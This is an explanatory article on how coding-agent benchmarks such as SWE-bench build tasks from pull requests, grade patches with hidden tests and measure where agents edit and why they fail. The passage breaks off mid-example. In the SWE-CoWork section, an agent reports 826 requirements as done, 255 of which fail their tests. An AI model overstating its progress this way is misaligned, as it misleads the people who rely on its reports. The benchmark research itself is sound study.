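# Judging Coding Agents by Their Edits and Their Test Results

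## How a coding-agent benchmark sets and scores a task

A coding-agent benchmark is a set of programming tasks, usually taken from real software projects, with an automatic way to grade each attempt. AI companies and independent researchers use these benchmarks to compare how well language models program and to track progress from one model to the next. The best-known family began in 2023 with SWE-bench, short for "software engineering benchmark", and several later benchmarks follow its design.

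A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to read files, edit them and run commands in a code repository, which holds a project's code and the history of changes to it. The software around the model is called the scaffold. It supplies the tools, the prompt and the loop in which the model takes an action, receives the result and chooses the next action. The full record of actions and results in one run is called the trajectory. The choice of scaffold can change scores substantially. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o resolved 23% of the tasks in one scaffold and 33.2% in another. A score therefore measures the model and scaffold together. To compare models alone, SWE-bench's developers also run each one in the same minimal scaffold, which offers only a command line.

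At the end of a run, the agent submits a patch, which lists the lines of code to remove and the lines to add. The grader then runs unit tests on the changed code. A unit test is a short program that calls one piece of the software and checks the result against a known answer. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) includes a simple example from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user had reported that the function `kernS` crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The test for this bug calls `kernS` on that input and passes if the function returns the right expression.

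### Making a task from a pull request

Developers on the code-hosting site GitHub report bugs and request features in posts called issues. Someone with a solution opens a pull request, a proposal to add a patch to the project, and often includes new tests. If the project's maintainers accept the proposal, they merge it. A merged pull request can supply all the parts of a benchmark task: a description of the problem, the original code, an accepted solution, and tests that distinguish the repaired code from the broken code. The accepted solution becomes the reference patch, which many papers call the gold patch.

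*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) started from 93,139 pull requests in 12 popular Python projects. The researchers kept the 11,407 merged ones that resolved an issue and also changed a test file. In each of these, a script assigned changes to files with a word such as "test" in their path to the hidden tests, and the remaining changes to the reference patch. For the task description, the researchers used the issue's title and text, plus only those comments posted before work on the pull request began, to avoid revealing the solution.

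Then, for each candidate, they installed the old version, added the tests and ran them, applied the reference patch, and ran the tests again. A test that fails on the original code and passes with the reference patch is a fail-to-pass test, and it represents the problem in the issue. A pass-to-pass test passes both times and checks behavior that the change should not affect. The researchers discarded candidates that had no fail-to-pass test or would not install. They also discarded those whose tests seemed to call a function or class that only the reference patch had created, since nobody could guess its name from the issue.

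That left 2,294 tasks, about one for every forty of the original pull requests. In the median task, the codebase has nearly 400,000 lines, the reference patch changes around 15 lines inside one function, and the grader runs one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

Brand and Denain point out that merged pull requests with their own tests tend to fix small, isolated bugs, so collecting tasks this way favors that kind of work. In SWE-bench Verified, the 500-task selection they examined, 87% of the tasks are bug fixes, and nearly half come from the web framework Django.

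SWE-Bench Pro (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI, takes its tasks from pairs of consecutive commits (saved versions of a project) that together capture a change, so a task doesn't need a well-written issue behind it. People then wrote the problem statement, a list of requirements based on what the tests check and, where necessary, the names of the functions and classes that the tests call. The reference patches are larger, averaging 107.4 lines across 4.1 files.

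The added text raises scores substantially. With it, OpenAI's GPT-5 resolved 25.9% of the public tasks and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 resolved 22.7%. With the problem statement alone, they resolved 8.4% and 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to valid solutions that failed because the tests accept only a narrow set. Some of the drop may also come from agents that built the wrong thing because they weren't told what to build, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

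### Grading one attempt

One example task comes from Matplotlib, a Python plotting library. A user reported that a plotting function's `sharex` and `sharey` options accept `True` and `False` but raise an error for `1` and `0`. An evaluator who gives this task to a coding agent follows these steps.

1. The evaluator restores the repository to its state before the fix, inside an isolated container with the right supporting software. In the setup that the research organization Epoch AI describes on its page *SWE-bench Verified*, the container has no network access and no project history from after the date of the issue. Otherwise the agent could look up the human solution.
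2. The agent receives the issue text and the old code. It does not receive the hidden tests. It can read files, run the project's existing tests, write new ones and revise its edits until it submits a patch.
3. The grading script takes a fresh copy of the old code, adds the hidden tests and applies the agent's patch. If the patch does not fit the code, the script tries to repair its formatting and apply it once more. A second failure means a score of zero.
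4. The script runs the tests and looks up every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test in the results. The task counts as resolved only if all of them pass. A test that is missing from the results counts as a failure.

The Matplotlib task has one fail-to-pass test and 39 pass-to-pass tests. Jimenez and colleagues gave it to Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, which had no agent tools and wrote its patch in one attempt from the issue and the relevant files. Claude 2 added `1` and `0` as special cases to the existing check. The human developer instead treated every non-text value as a true-or-false value and also removed an old warning. The tests check only how the program behaves, and Claude 2's patch passed them.

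On a task from Sphinx, a documentation generator, a model that the researchers had trained edited the correct function and still failed. The task was to make the function respect a configuration setting. The model's patch made the function behave as if the setting were always on, so it failed a hidden test that ran with the setting off. A measure of location would still credit the model with finding the function. One such measure is edit recall, the share of the functions changed by the reference patch that the agent also changed.

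Because every required test must pass, a patch that passes 39 of 40 tests scores the same as an empty one. Jimenez and colleagues show how much variety the rule conceals. When Claude 2 received the files that the reference patch edits, 1,078 of its patches fitted the code, with these results:

| Result on the hidden tests | Patches |
|---|---|
| All fail-to-pass and all pass-to-pass tests pass | 110 |
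| All fail-to-pass tests pass, but some existing behavior breaks | 26 |
| Some fail-to-pass tests pass | 35 |
| No fail-to-pass test passes | 907 |

The resolve rate is the share of tasks on which every required test passes. Only the 110 patches in the top row count toward it, so the resolve rate is 110 out of 2,294 tasks, or 4.8%. Companies usually publish the resolve rate as a model's SWE-bench score.

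Evaluators can base their scores on different numbers of tasks. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 Verified tasks because they do not run reliably on its machines, and it notes that the published GPT-5 result covered 477. The effect is usually slight. For one model Epoch AI checked, leaving out the 16 tasks would lower the score from 59.9% to 59.8%.

### Four possible outcomes

The benchmark uses the test result as a proxy for whether the patch does what the issue requires, which nobody judges directly during grading. A correct patch can pass or fail the tests, and so can an incorrect one.

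| | Hidden tests pass | Hidden tests fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct patch** | Resolved, and rightly so | False rejection |
| **Wrong or incomplete patch** | False pass | Unresolved, and rightly so |

A false rejection occurs when the tests reject a correct patch. OpenAI describes a SWE-bench task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn where this is very likely. In the issue, a user reports that the library ignores a parameter called `copy` and asks whether this is intended. The hidden test passes only if the new code issues a deprecation warning in the exact wording that developers settled on in a pull request discussion, which the agent never sees. An agent that reasonably interprets the issue as a request to make the parameter work therefore fails.

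A false pass occurs when a wrong or incomplete patch passes the tests. This can happen when the tests cover only part of the requested change. It can also happen when a patch breaks something elsewhere in the project, because Brand and Denain explain that the grader runs only the test files that the original pull request touched.

The two errors push the resolve rate in opposite directions. Suppose an agent submits 100 patches, of which 70 are correct. If the tests fail 10 of the correct patches and pass 6 of the incorrect ones, the resolve rate is 66% (60 correct patches plus 6 incorrect ones). That is four points below the true 70%, although 16 of the 100 verdicts are wrong. The verdict on a single patch is therefore less reliable than the overall score suggests.

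Despite this, tests became the standard because they are easy to repeat and need no human or AI judge. Once the container exists, anyone can grade a patch using only some computing time. Jimenez and colleagues could also collect thousands of tasks with little manual work because the projects' developers had already written the tests.

OpenAI observes in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that contributors write the tests in a pull request to check one specific change, and that these tests do not define a general standard for every acceptable solution. Deng and colleagues concede that a task may have correct solutions that fail the original tests. Jimenez and colleagues worried in 2023 that model-written code is often less thorough, efficient or readable than human code, so they considered testing alone insufficient to show that it is reliable.

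### From SWE-bench to SWE-Bench Pro

In the original SWE-bench evaluation, the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks when a search program chose which files it saw. By August 2024 the top agents had reached 20%, and OpenAI had found tasks that seemed hard or impossible for reasons unrelated to skill. It had 93 software developers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewers per task, and dropped the 68.3% in which at least one reviewer found a serious fault. OpenAI and the SWE-bench team published 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified, on which GPT-4o's best result was 33.2%, compared with 16% on the original set. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published when the top score on Verified was 80.9%, OpenAI explained that it had stopped reporting the benchmark because some tests were faulty and models had seen some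 of the solutions in training. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, 731 of them public. Scale AI had launched Pro in September 2025, when GPT-5 led with 23.3% and most top models scored over 70% on Verified. Within eight months the best public score on Pro was 80.3%, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after auditing the benchmark. Other researchers extended the design beyond Python with SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 tasks in nine programming languages, according to *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026).

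The 80.3% is the score of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. R&D World (2026), citing Anthropic documents from June of that year, lists it at 95.5% on Verified, and lists Claude Fable 5 at 80.0% on Pro and 95.0% on Verified. So few Verified tasks are left unresolved that the benchmark can hardly separate the strongest models, and companies have begun to report other tests. According to InfoQ (2026), OpenAI reported coding scores for GPT-6 Astra of 74.1% on DeepSWE v1.1 and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, grades patches against criteria for whether a project could merge the code. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score on it, 45.5%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%.

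## Measuring the edits and the tests separately

The resolve rate records only whether each run resolved its task. With the trajectory, the patch and the full test log, an evaluator can measure where the agent edited, what share of the tests its patch passed, and whether the task counts as resolved. The grader already produces the last two. Finding where the agent edited takes extra work, since someone has to compare its actions with the reference patch.

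### Recall and precision

In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for 16,758 trajectories from seven models in three scaffolds. They treated each reference patch as a list of the files and functions it changes, on average 1.4 files and 2.1 functions. They divided each trajectory into three stages (searching for files, reading functions and editing functions) and calculated recall and precision for each.

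Recall is the share of the reference places that the agent reached. Precision is the share of the agent's places that belong to the reference. If R is the set of places in the reference patch and A is the agent's set, then:

- recall = |R ∩ A| / |R|
- precision = |R ∩ A| / |A|

Here |R ∩ A| is the number of places that appear in both sets. The same formulas apply at every stage, with different contents in the sets.

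| Stage | Reference set R | Agent's set A |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Files that the reference patch changes | Files that the agent viewed |
| Read | Functions that the reference patch changes | Functions that appeared in the agent's tool results |
| Edit | Functions that the reference patch changes | Functions that the agent's patch changes |

A script fills the agent's sets by labeling each tool call in the trajectory as a view, an edit or something else. This is easy when the scaffold has separate tools for viewing and editing, but when the agent has only a command line, the script must recognize the many shell commands that can print part of a file. Any view it misses lowers the measured recall, so small differences in recall between scaffolds may not be meaningful.

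On SWE-bench Verified, average search recall was between 0.72 and 0.78 in the three scaffolds, and average edit recall was between 0.45 and 0.68. Precision was far lower, at 0.08 to 0.12 for files viewed and 0.04 to 0.06 for functions read. Kim and colleagues estimate that agents looked at 8 to 12 times as many files as necessary.

Edit recall is undefined when the reference patch only adds new functions or changes code outside any function, because R is then empty and the formula divides by zero. *SWE-Adept* (2026) leaves out 26 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection from SWE-bench, because their reference patches change no existing function. Its function-level scores therefore cover 274 tasks, while its resolve rates cover all 300. Edit precision is likewise undefined when an agent changes no functions.

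### One run, three readings

Suppose an issue asks for a reporting tool to accept dates written as week numbers. The reference patch changes three functions in two files: the date parser, the date validator and the function that writes dates to an exported report. The agent views 8 files and reads 30 functions, including all the files and functions that the reference patch changes. It then edits the parser, the validator and two helper functions that the reference patch doesn't change. The agent's patch passes 3 of the 4 fail-to-pass tests and all 60 pass-to-pass tests.

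| Reading | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Search recall and precision | 2/2 and 2/8 | 1.00 and 0.25 |
| Read recall and precision | 3/3 and 3/30 | 1.00 and 0.10 |
| Edit recall and precision | 2/3 and 2/4 | 0.67 and 0.50 |
| Fail-to-pass tests passed | 3/4 | 75% |
| Pass-to-pass tests passed | 60/60 | 100% |
| All tests passed | 63/64 | 98% |
| Task resolved | One required test fails | No |

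The patch passes 98% of the tests but scores zero. The 98% overstates its progress, because an empty patch would also pass the 60 pass-to-pass tests, which make up 94% of the total. On a task with SWE-bench's median counts of one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, an empty patch would pass 98%. The share of fail-to-pass tests a patch passes is a better measure of progress. The pass-to-pass share is best used separately, to check whether the patch damaged the existing software.

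The location reading suggests where to look for the fault. The agent read the export function but did not change it, so if the failing test checks an exported report, the missing edit is the likely cause. The numbers aren't enough to confirm this, because the agent may have tried to handle exports in one of the helper functions and made a mistake there. Finding out would mean reading the failing test next to the patch.

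### How far apart the test readings lie

On large tasks, an agent can pass most of the new tests and still complete almost none of the tasks. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) puts agents in a simulated software company with 26 colleagues. Each agent starts from a brief handoff, collects the requirements from colleagues and workplace records, and builds the change. Each of the 101 assignments uses a different repository. The reference solutions add nearly 3,000 lines in 60 files on average, according to *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (2026), an article on the German AI site KIberblick. An assignment is complete only if all its tests pass.

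| Model | Fail-to-pass tests passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| GPT-6 Astra, with all requirements supplied at the start | about 79% | 8 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

The two leading models swap places depending on the reading, though a difference of one assignment is too small to rank them.

Supplying the requirements helped GPT-6 Astra pass about 16 percentage points more of the tests, but surprisingly, it completed no more assignments. If every assignment had six independent parts and the agent got each one right 63% of the time, it would complete 0.63^6, or about 6%, of the assignments, which is close to the real result. At 79% per part, it would complete 24%. Since the real number did not rise, the parts can't be independent in this way. The extra passes must have come mostly in assignments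 where something else still failed.

Missing information explains only some of the failures. Claude Opus 5.5 obtained 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. But KIberblick reports that, among the failed tests the researchers could trace to a requirement, 56% involved one that the agent knew about and did not implement properly. The agent's reports on its work were also unreliable. Of 826 requirements it reported as done, 255 failed their tests. A language model plays the colleagues, so the completion rates may not carry over to a real workplace. But the gap between the two readings does not depend on the colleagues, since it remained when GPT-6 Astra had every requirement from the start.

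The pattern also appears in results from Stripe Evals, a benchmark in which agents build payment integrations. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) reports that agents scored 78.1% on average but met all the requirements in just 29.4% of their runs.

Reporting test results for new and existing behavior separately can show where agents fail. In *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), agents look for bugs in interactive software. One test checks the behavior that the agent should repair, and a preservation test checks that working features still work. The best of 15 agents, Grok 4.6 in the Cursor scaffold, passed 59.0% of the 200 tasks. It passed the preservation test on every task, and no agent fell below 97.5% on that test, so nearly all the failures were bugs that the agents did not find or repair. In the original SWE-bench experiment, by contrast, some of Claude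 2's patches passed every fail-to-pass test but broke something else. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but resolve rates alone would not show an evaluator which kind of failure occurred.

### When no task is resolved

A resolve rate can't rank models if all of them score zero. This happened on ProgramBench, a Meta benchmark in which the agent receives a working program and its documentation but not its source code. The agent must write new code, in any programming language, that behaves the same way. In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 200 programs, from small command-line tools to the database SQLite. As of May 2026, none of the models had fully reproduced any program.

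The researchers therefore also report the share of tests passed on each task. Claude Opus 4.7 passed at least 95% of the tests on 3.0% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 on 2.5%, while six of the other models never reached that level. The researchers can't score where the agent makes its edits on these tasks, because it starts without any code and can organize its program however it likes.

Yang and colleagues warn that the share of tests passed is useful only for comparing models with one another. One failed test can indicate a fundamental flaw, and the share does not reliably track how much of the program works, partly because tests are unevenly distributed across features. If a program has ten features and 20 tests, with 11 tests for one feature and one for each of the others, an agent that builds only the heavily tested feature passes 55% of the tests with a tenth of the program. For this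 reason, Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, a 50-task set on the same premise, removes redundant tests. Some other graders give important checks more weight.

The method of averaging also affects the score. ProgramBench has 248,853 tests, with between 224 and 14,645 per task. If an evaluator pooled all the tests into one percentage, the largest task would determine about 6% of the score, roughly 12 times as much as it would if all tasks counted equally. Calculating a percentage for each task and then averaging those percentages gives every task equal weight.

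### What a location match can show

Edit recall measures every attempt against one human solution, which makes sense only if correct solutions usually change the same places. To check this, Kim and colleagues compared the successful patches for the 350 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that two or more models had resolved. In 93.7% of these tasks, all the successful models had changed exactly the same functions.

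This is good evidence that the location of a fix is rarely arbitrary, but the figure probably overstates the agreement across all tasks. The researchers acknowledge that tasks several models can solve tend to be easier, and harder tasks may leave more room for different designs. The hidden tests may also filter the sample, because they come from the same pull request as the reference patch. A valid fix in an unusual place may be more likely to fail them, and the comparison includes only patches that pass.

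Even among the successful runs, 106 (8.6%) had an edit recall below 0.8. The researchers read some of these low-recall patches and found that certain agents had changed only some of the reference functions, such as two out of four. Others had fixed the bug in a different part of the code. In one case, the agent changed `contenttypes/fields.py` instead of `fields/__init__.py`, which the reference patch changed. All these patches passed the tests, so a low edit recall is a reason to inspect a patch but does not establish that the patch is wrong. If an agent made only half of the reference edits, the reviewer should also consider whether the other half was unnecessary or the tests did not cover it.

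Edit recall has the opposite weakness. It gives two different patches to the same function the same score, even if one fixes the bug and the other, like the Sphinx patch described earlier, gets the behavior wrong.

Widening the reference set could make the measure less strict. Kim and colleagues tried adding the functions that directly call the changed ones or are called by them, which made the set 11.7 times larger. The models' ranking by recall stayed the same, but the measure became much less useful for telling different kinds of failure apart, so the researchers kept the strict version.

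Readers should interpret edit precision more cautiously than edit recall. Edit precision averaged only 0.15 to 0.25 in the three scaffolds, which would mean that most of the functions agents changed were outside the reference. That is hard to reconcile with successful agents changing the same functions in 93.7% of tasks. The precision figures may be low because they include functions in the tests and temporary scripts that agents write as they work. Evaluators who report edit precision should say whether they count such files.

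### Finding the file and missing the lines

Search recall gives full credit for opening the right file, even if the agent reads the wrong part of it. *SWE-Explore* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures reading more finely, on 848 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual. The agent receives the issue and the repository and, instead of writing a patch, returns the five regions of code it considers most relevant, each a range of lines in a file.

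An agent often has to understand code that it will not change, so the reference patch can't serve as the standard here. The researchers collected at least two successful trajectories for each task and kept the lines that all the runs had read. A language model then added a few regions that seemed essential, and the researchers checked the results by hand. On average, the resulting reference covers 1,578 lines in 4.3 files, while the patches change only 1.4 files. This makes the low search precision in Kim and colleagues' study less concerning, since some of the "unnecessary" files were probably useful background.

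Five general coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, found 64% to 68% of the reference files but only 14% to 19% of the reference lines. The limit of five regions does not explain the low line figure, because the reference regions cover 95% of the lines under the same limit. But the agents may have read more than they listed.

To measure how much the missing lines matter, Zhang and colleagues hid most of the repository from a patch-writing agent. They showed it 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the key regions and ran the hidden tests on its patches. On the easier of two 150-task sets, the resolve rate stayed low through 50% and jumped between 50% and 75%. A repair seems to require several pieces of code together, so an agent that finds half of them gets much less than half the benefit. Once 75% of the regions were visible, adding irrelevant code did little harm.

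The threshold did not hold everywhere. On the harder set, the resolve rate changed much less as more code became visible, probably because those tasks were too difficult for the models. On the easier set, the agents did slightly better with no code at all than with a quarter of the key regions. The researchers suspect that the models remembered some of these well-known projects from training.

File-level measures are still useful for a rough comparison. Zhang and colleagues gave the regions chosen by different search tools to the same patch-writing agent and compared the tools' scores with the resulting resolve rates. The share of reference files found (file recall) had a correlation of 0.93 with the resolve rate, against 0.62 for the share of reference lines found (line recall). When only the tools' rank order was compared, the correlation was 0.80 for line recall and 0.70 for file recall.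 File recall separates good search tools from poor ones, and line recall is more useful for ranking them. Neither measures how well the agent writes the patch. Even when the agent received the reference regions directly, it resolved only 59.7% of the tasks.

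## Why an agent edits the right code and still fails

Agents that received the relevant code directly still failed on about 40% of the tasks, so finding the code is only part of a repair. To learn why a run failed, an evaluator needs the trajectory, the submitted patch, the test log and the reference patch. Looking for the earliest mistake first helps, because an agent that never finds the right file will also write the wrong code, and an evaluator who examines only that code will miss the cause.

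### Five checks for a failed run

1. Wrong file. The evaluator lists every file that the agent edited during the run and checks whether the files in the reference patch are among them. Al Mamun and Uddin (2026), in *BLAGENT*, give an example from Django. The issue asked for a field type, `FilePathField`, to accept a function in place of a fixed path. Agentless, a repair program that works through fixed steps, changed the code that writes database migrations and left the field alone. When it worked on the right file, it fixed the field. With a better file search, its resolve rate rose by over 20%.
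2. Right file, wrong function. The evaluator makes the same comparison for functions. In the week-number example above, the agent edited the parser and the validator but not the export function. As noted earlier, a mismatch is only a reason to inspect the patch.
3. Right function, wrong change. The evaluator reads the failing test next to the patch and looks for the case that the patch gets wrong. The Sphinx patch described earlier belongs here, since it worked only with the setting on.
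4. Correct change later lost. The final patch does not show a fix that the agent wrote and then removed. The evaluator has to replay the edits in order and, after each one, compare the code with the reference patch or run the tests.
5. Other code broken. If every fail-to-pass test passes and a pass-to-pass test fails, the patch damaged existing behavior. An agent can cause this kind of damage even when it understands the problem. Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, describe a run on Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, whose settings for ignoring files had no effect in one mode. The agent reasoned correctly about the bug, but its first change made Pylint ignore every file.

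If none of these explains the failure, the tests may have rejected a correct patch. The studies below do not count such patches separately, so some of the failures they report may not be the agents' fault.

### How often the failure follows the right edit

Kim and colleagues automated the comparison of places for their 16,758 trajectories. Their script puts each failed run in the first of four groups whose condition it meets:

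- Search failure: the agent viewed fewer than half of the files that the reference patch changes.
- Read failure: the agent viewed at least half of those files but saw fewer than half of the functions that the reference patch changes.
- Edit-target failure: the agent saw at least half of those functions but changed fewer than half of them.
- Edit-quality failure: the agent changed at least half of the functions, and its patch still failed.

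On SWE-bench Verified, edit-quality failures made up 60% to 69% of the failures of the five stronger models (OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini and three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models) in two scaffolds, SWE-agent and OpenHands. In the third scaffold, LiveSWEAgent, which gives the agent only a command line, the share was 58% to 68% for three of the five models but only 33% and 40% for the two Qwen models built for coding.

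The two weakest models failed at an earlier stage more often. In SWE-agent, 41.1% of Qwen3-8B's classified failures were search failures, compared with 6.7% of GPT-5's. The real gap is probably wider, because the script leaves out runs that ended before the agent produced readable results or edits. Qwen3-8B failed about 434 of the 500 tasks, and the script could classify only 253 of those runs.

The threshold of one half is lenient. An agent that changes one of two needed functions has a recall of exactly 0.5, so the script records that it edited the right place. The agent in the week-number example changed two of three functions, so it would also count as an edit-quality failure, although it may have failed only because it didn't change the third.

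Kim and colleagues repeated the count in SWE-agent with a threshold of 0.7, which requires an agent to change every function in the reference patch if there are three or fewer. The edit-quality share for the stronger models fell to between 53% and 59%. The main finding still holds, but a more cautious version is that somewhat over half of these models' failures came after they had edited nearly all the right functions.

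The script collects every edit the agent makes during a run, including edits it later undoes, so the final patch of an edit-quality failure may not touch the right functions at all.

The pattern also depends on the benchmark. Kim and colleagues ran the same analysis on PolyBench Verified, which has 382 tasks in Python, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript. There, more of the failures came from not finding or not reading the code. The results for GPT-5 show the shift in all three scaffolds:

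| Benchmark and scaffold | Search | Read | Edit target | Edit quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, SWE-agent | 6.7% | 4.3% | 20.9% | 68.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified, OpenHands | 11.4% | 3.2% | 17.7% | 67.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, LiveSWEAgent | 5.1% | 11.9% | 15.3% | 67.6% |
| PolyBench Verified, SWE-agent | 18.8% | 41.3% | 8.7% | 31.2% |
| PolyBench Verified, OpenHands | 19.8% | 36.6% | 9.9% | 33.7% |
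| PolyBench Verified, LiveSWEAgent | 16.7% | 54.8% | 4.6% | 23.8% |

Kim and colleagues suggest that repositories in several languages make the code harder to locate. Larger patches don't explain the difficulty, since PolyBench's reference patches average 1.6 files and 2.4 functions, only slightly more than those in SWE-bench Verified.

Some read failures may also be runs where the agent viewed the function but the script missed it. The script checks reading before editing, so it labels such a run a read failure even if the agent went on to change that function. Recognizing functions in four languages is harder than in one, and the high share of read failures in the command-line scaffold fits this explanation.

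### What the wrong edits look like

The edit-quality group contains every failure that the other conditions don't cover. Kim and colleagues used a second rule to sort the 914 edit-quality failures of all seven models in SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified. The rule uses three measurements of the agent's edits to the files in the reference patch: the number of edits, the share of the reference patch's deleted lines that appear in them, and the share of its added words and symbols that appear in them.

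If both shares are above one half, the rule labels the run as a near-correct edit that the agent later lost. If the match is partial, the label is wrong logic or an incomplete fix. If the match is poor and the agent edited the file three or more times, the label is repeated unsuccessful edits. The rule sorts the remaining runs by features such as whether both patches add a new condition to the code, and labels any that are left "Wrong Function in File".

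| Kind of failure | Runs | Share of 914 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated edits that leave nothing useful | 266 | 29.1% |
| Near-correct edit later overwritten or spoiled | 97 | 10.6% |
| Wrong logic at the right place | 302 | 33.0% |
| Wrong function in the right file | 161 | 17.6% |
| Incomplete fix or missing special case | 72 | 7.9% |
| No recorded edit to the right file | 16 | 1.8% |

Kim and colleagues group the first two rows as Coherence Collapse, meaning that the agent reaches the right code and then abandons or damages its own progress. Together they account for 363 runs, or 39.7% of edit-quality failures and 22.6% of all classified failures in SWE-agent.

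On one Django task, GPT-5 repeatedly edited the right code, but none of those edits remained in its final patch. Django has to interpret dates with two-digit years, and the reference patch chooses the century by comparing those digits with the current year. GPT-5 found the right lines, but at turn 22 it replaced them with code that extracts the month and day. At turn 28 it rewrote the code that handles the year but left out the choice of century. Two more edits failed because the text they were meant to replace was no longer in the file. GPT-5 then gave up on that approach, and its final patch edits an unrelated file that handles database migrations.

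Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, describe a similar run by an older model, GPT-4, on a Django task with a one-line solution. GPT-4 found the correct file, then edited it repeatedly, producing 28 syntax errors, and never ran the project's tests. Claude 4 Sonnet, in the same scaffold, resolved the task with one edit. The two runs took 36 and 37 actions.

The near-correct cases are the most striking, because the agent seems to have had the answer and discarded it. Kim and colleagues compared the best intermediate edit in each of these 97 runs with the reference patch. Five edits were identical to the patch apart from details such as spacing, and all five pass the hidden tests when restored. Another 25 were close matches, 66 were partial matches and one was different.

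Five of the 914 runs, or about 0.5%, therefore show firm evidence that the agent wrote a complete fix and later destroyed it. Adding the close matches brings the total to 30 runs, or 3.3%, but a close match may contain the mistake that made the patch fail.

One of Kim and colleagues' examples fits the near-correct label only loosely. In a Matplotlib task, the reference patch lets a legend belong to part of a figure by replacing the class `Figure` with the broader `FigureBase` in an import and in a type check. GPT-5 added the correct import at turn 48. At turn 70 it corrected the type check, but in the same edit it added an extra step that the reference patch does not have. Judging by the edits they list, GPT-5 never had a complete, correct fix, because the edit that corrected the type check also introduced the step that spoiled the fix.

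### How reliable these labels are

The sorting rule labels a run as repeated editing if it has three edits and a poor match with the reference, without checking which edits remain in the final patch. Kim and colleagues nevertheless describe these runs as ones in which no edit to the right file remains. An agent that made three sensible edits based on a mistaken idea would get the same label as one that kept overwriting its own work. If the mistaken agent had made only two edits, its run would be labeled wrong logic or wrong function instead.

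"Wrong Function in File" is an especially doubtful label here. In every run in the group, the agent changed at least half of the reference functions, so it can't have missed the right functions altogether. Some of these agents may have changed one right function and one wrong one. Others may have written an unusual patch that fits none of the other labels.

A second member of the research team labeled 100 of the runs without seeing the rule's results. With the categories merged into three broad ones, the person's labels matched the rule's on 90% of the runs. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.80. In all ten mismatches, the person's label was Coherence Collapse and the rule's was not, which suggests that the rule does not overcount that category. With the more detailed categories, agreement was 77%. However, the second labeler used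 the rule's own category definitions, so this check shows that a person can apply the categories consistently but is weaker evidence that they describe the real causes.

The size of the Coherence Collapse group also depends on the cutoffs. When Kim and colleagues shifted them slightly, its share ranged from 36% to 56%, and it was always the largest or second-largest theme. On PolyBench, it accounted for 32.3% of 455 edit-quality failures, slightly less than wrong logic at 33.9%, although the researchers call it the largest theme on both benchmarks. The two were also close among GPT-5's failures on SWE-bench Verified, at 33.3% for Coherence Collapse and 34.2% for wrong logic, so it is safer to treat them as similarly common.

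### Twelve small fixes that no agent made

Tasks that every agent fails despite a short solution are useful for studying wrong edits, because the size of the change can't explain the failure. Mehtiyev and Assunção collected 9,374 trajectories from 19 agents, which combined eight scaffolds with 14 language models, on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Of these tasks, 29 were resolved by every agent, 55 by none, and 416 by only some.

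In 12 of the 55 unsolved tasks, the reference patch changes at most ten lines in a single file. Human reviewers estimated that four of these tasks would take less than 15 minutes and the other eight between 15 minutes and an hour.

The researchers first compared these tasks with 25 tasks that had similarly small patches and that every agent resolved. They tested 90 features of the patches, tests and issues, and five differed at the usual significance level of 0.05, where chance alone would produce four or five. The clearest difference was in the number of fail-to-pass tests, which averaged 2.42 in the unsolved tasks and 1.24 in the others. More required tests give a patch more ways to fail, but three of the 12 unsolved tasks have only one such test.

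They then read the trajectories of the best-performing agents. The best agent found the right file in all 12 tasks and edited it in ten, but it failed every task. Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that in ten of the tasks the agent misjudged where the change belonged or how far it should reach. For instance, it might change the code that calls a faulty function instead of the function itself. In another task, the agent wrote a correct fix and then abandoned it, which matches the lost fixes in the study by Kim and colleagues. In the last, it used the wrong commands in TeX, a language for typesetting mathematical text.

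Their main example is `matplotlib-23476`, a task with a three-line solution. On a high-density screen, such as that of a Mac with an M1 chip, Matplotlib doubles a figure's resolution, measured in dots per inch (DPI), and keeps the original value in a separate variable. The bug appears when a user saves the figure with pickle, Python's standard tool for storing objects, and loads it again. For a figure that starts at 100 DPI, it works like this:

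1. Matplotlib displays the figure and raises its resolution to 200 DPI.
2. The method that prepares the figure for saving, `__getstate__`, stores the value 200 instead of 100.
3. When the user loads the figure, Matplotlib takes 200 as the original value and doubles it to 400.
4. After the next save and load, the value is 800.

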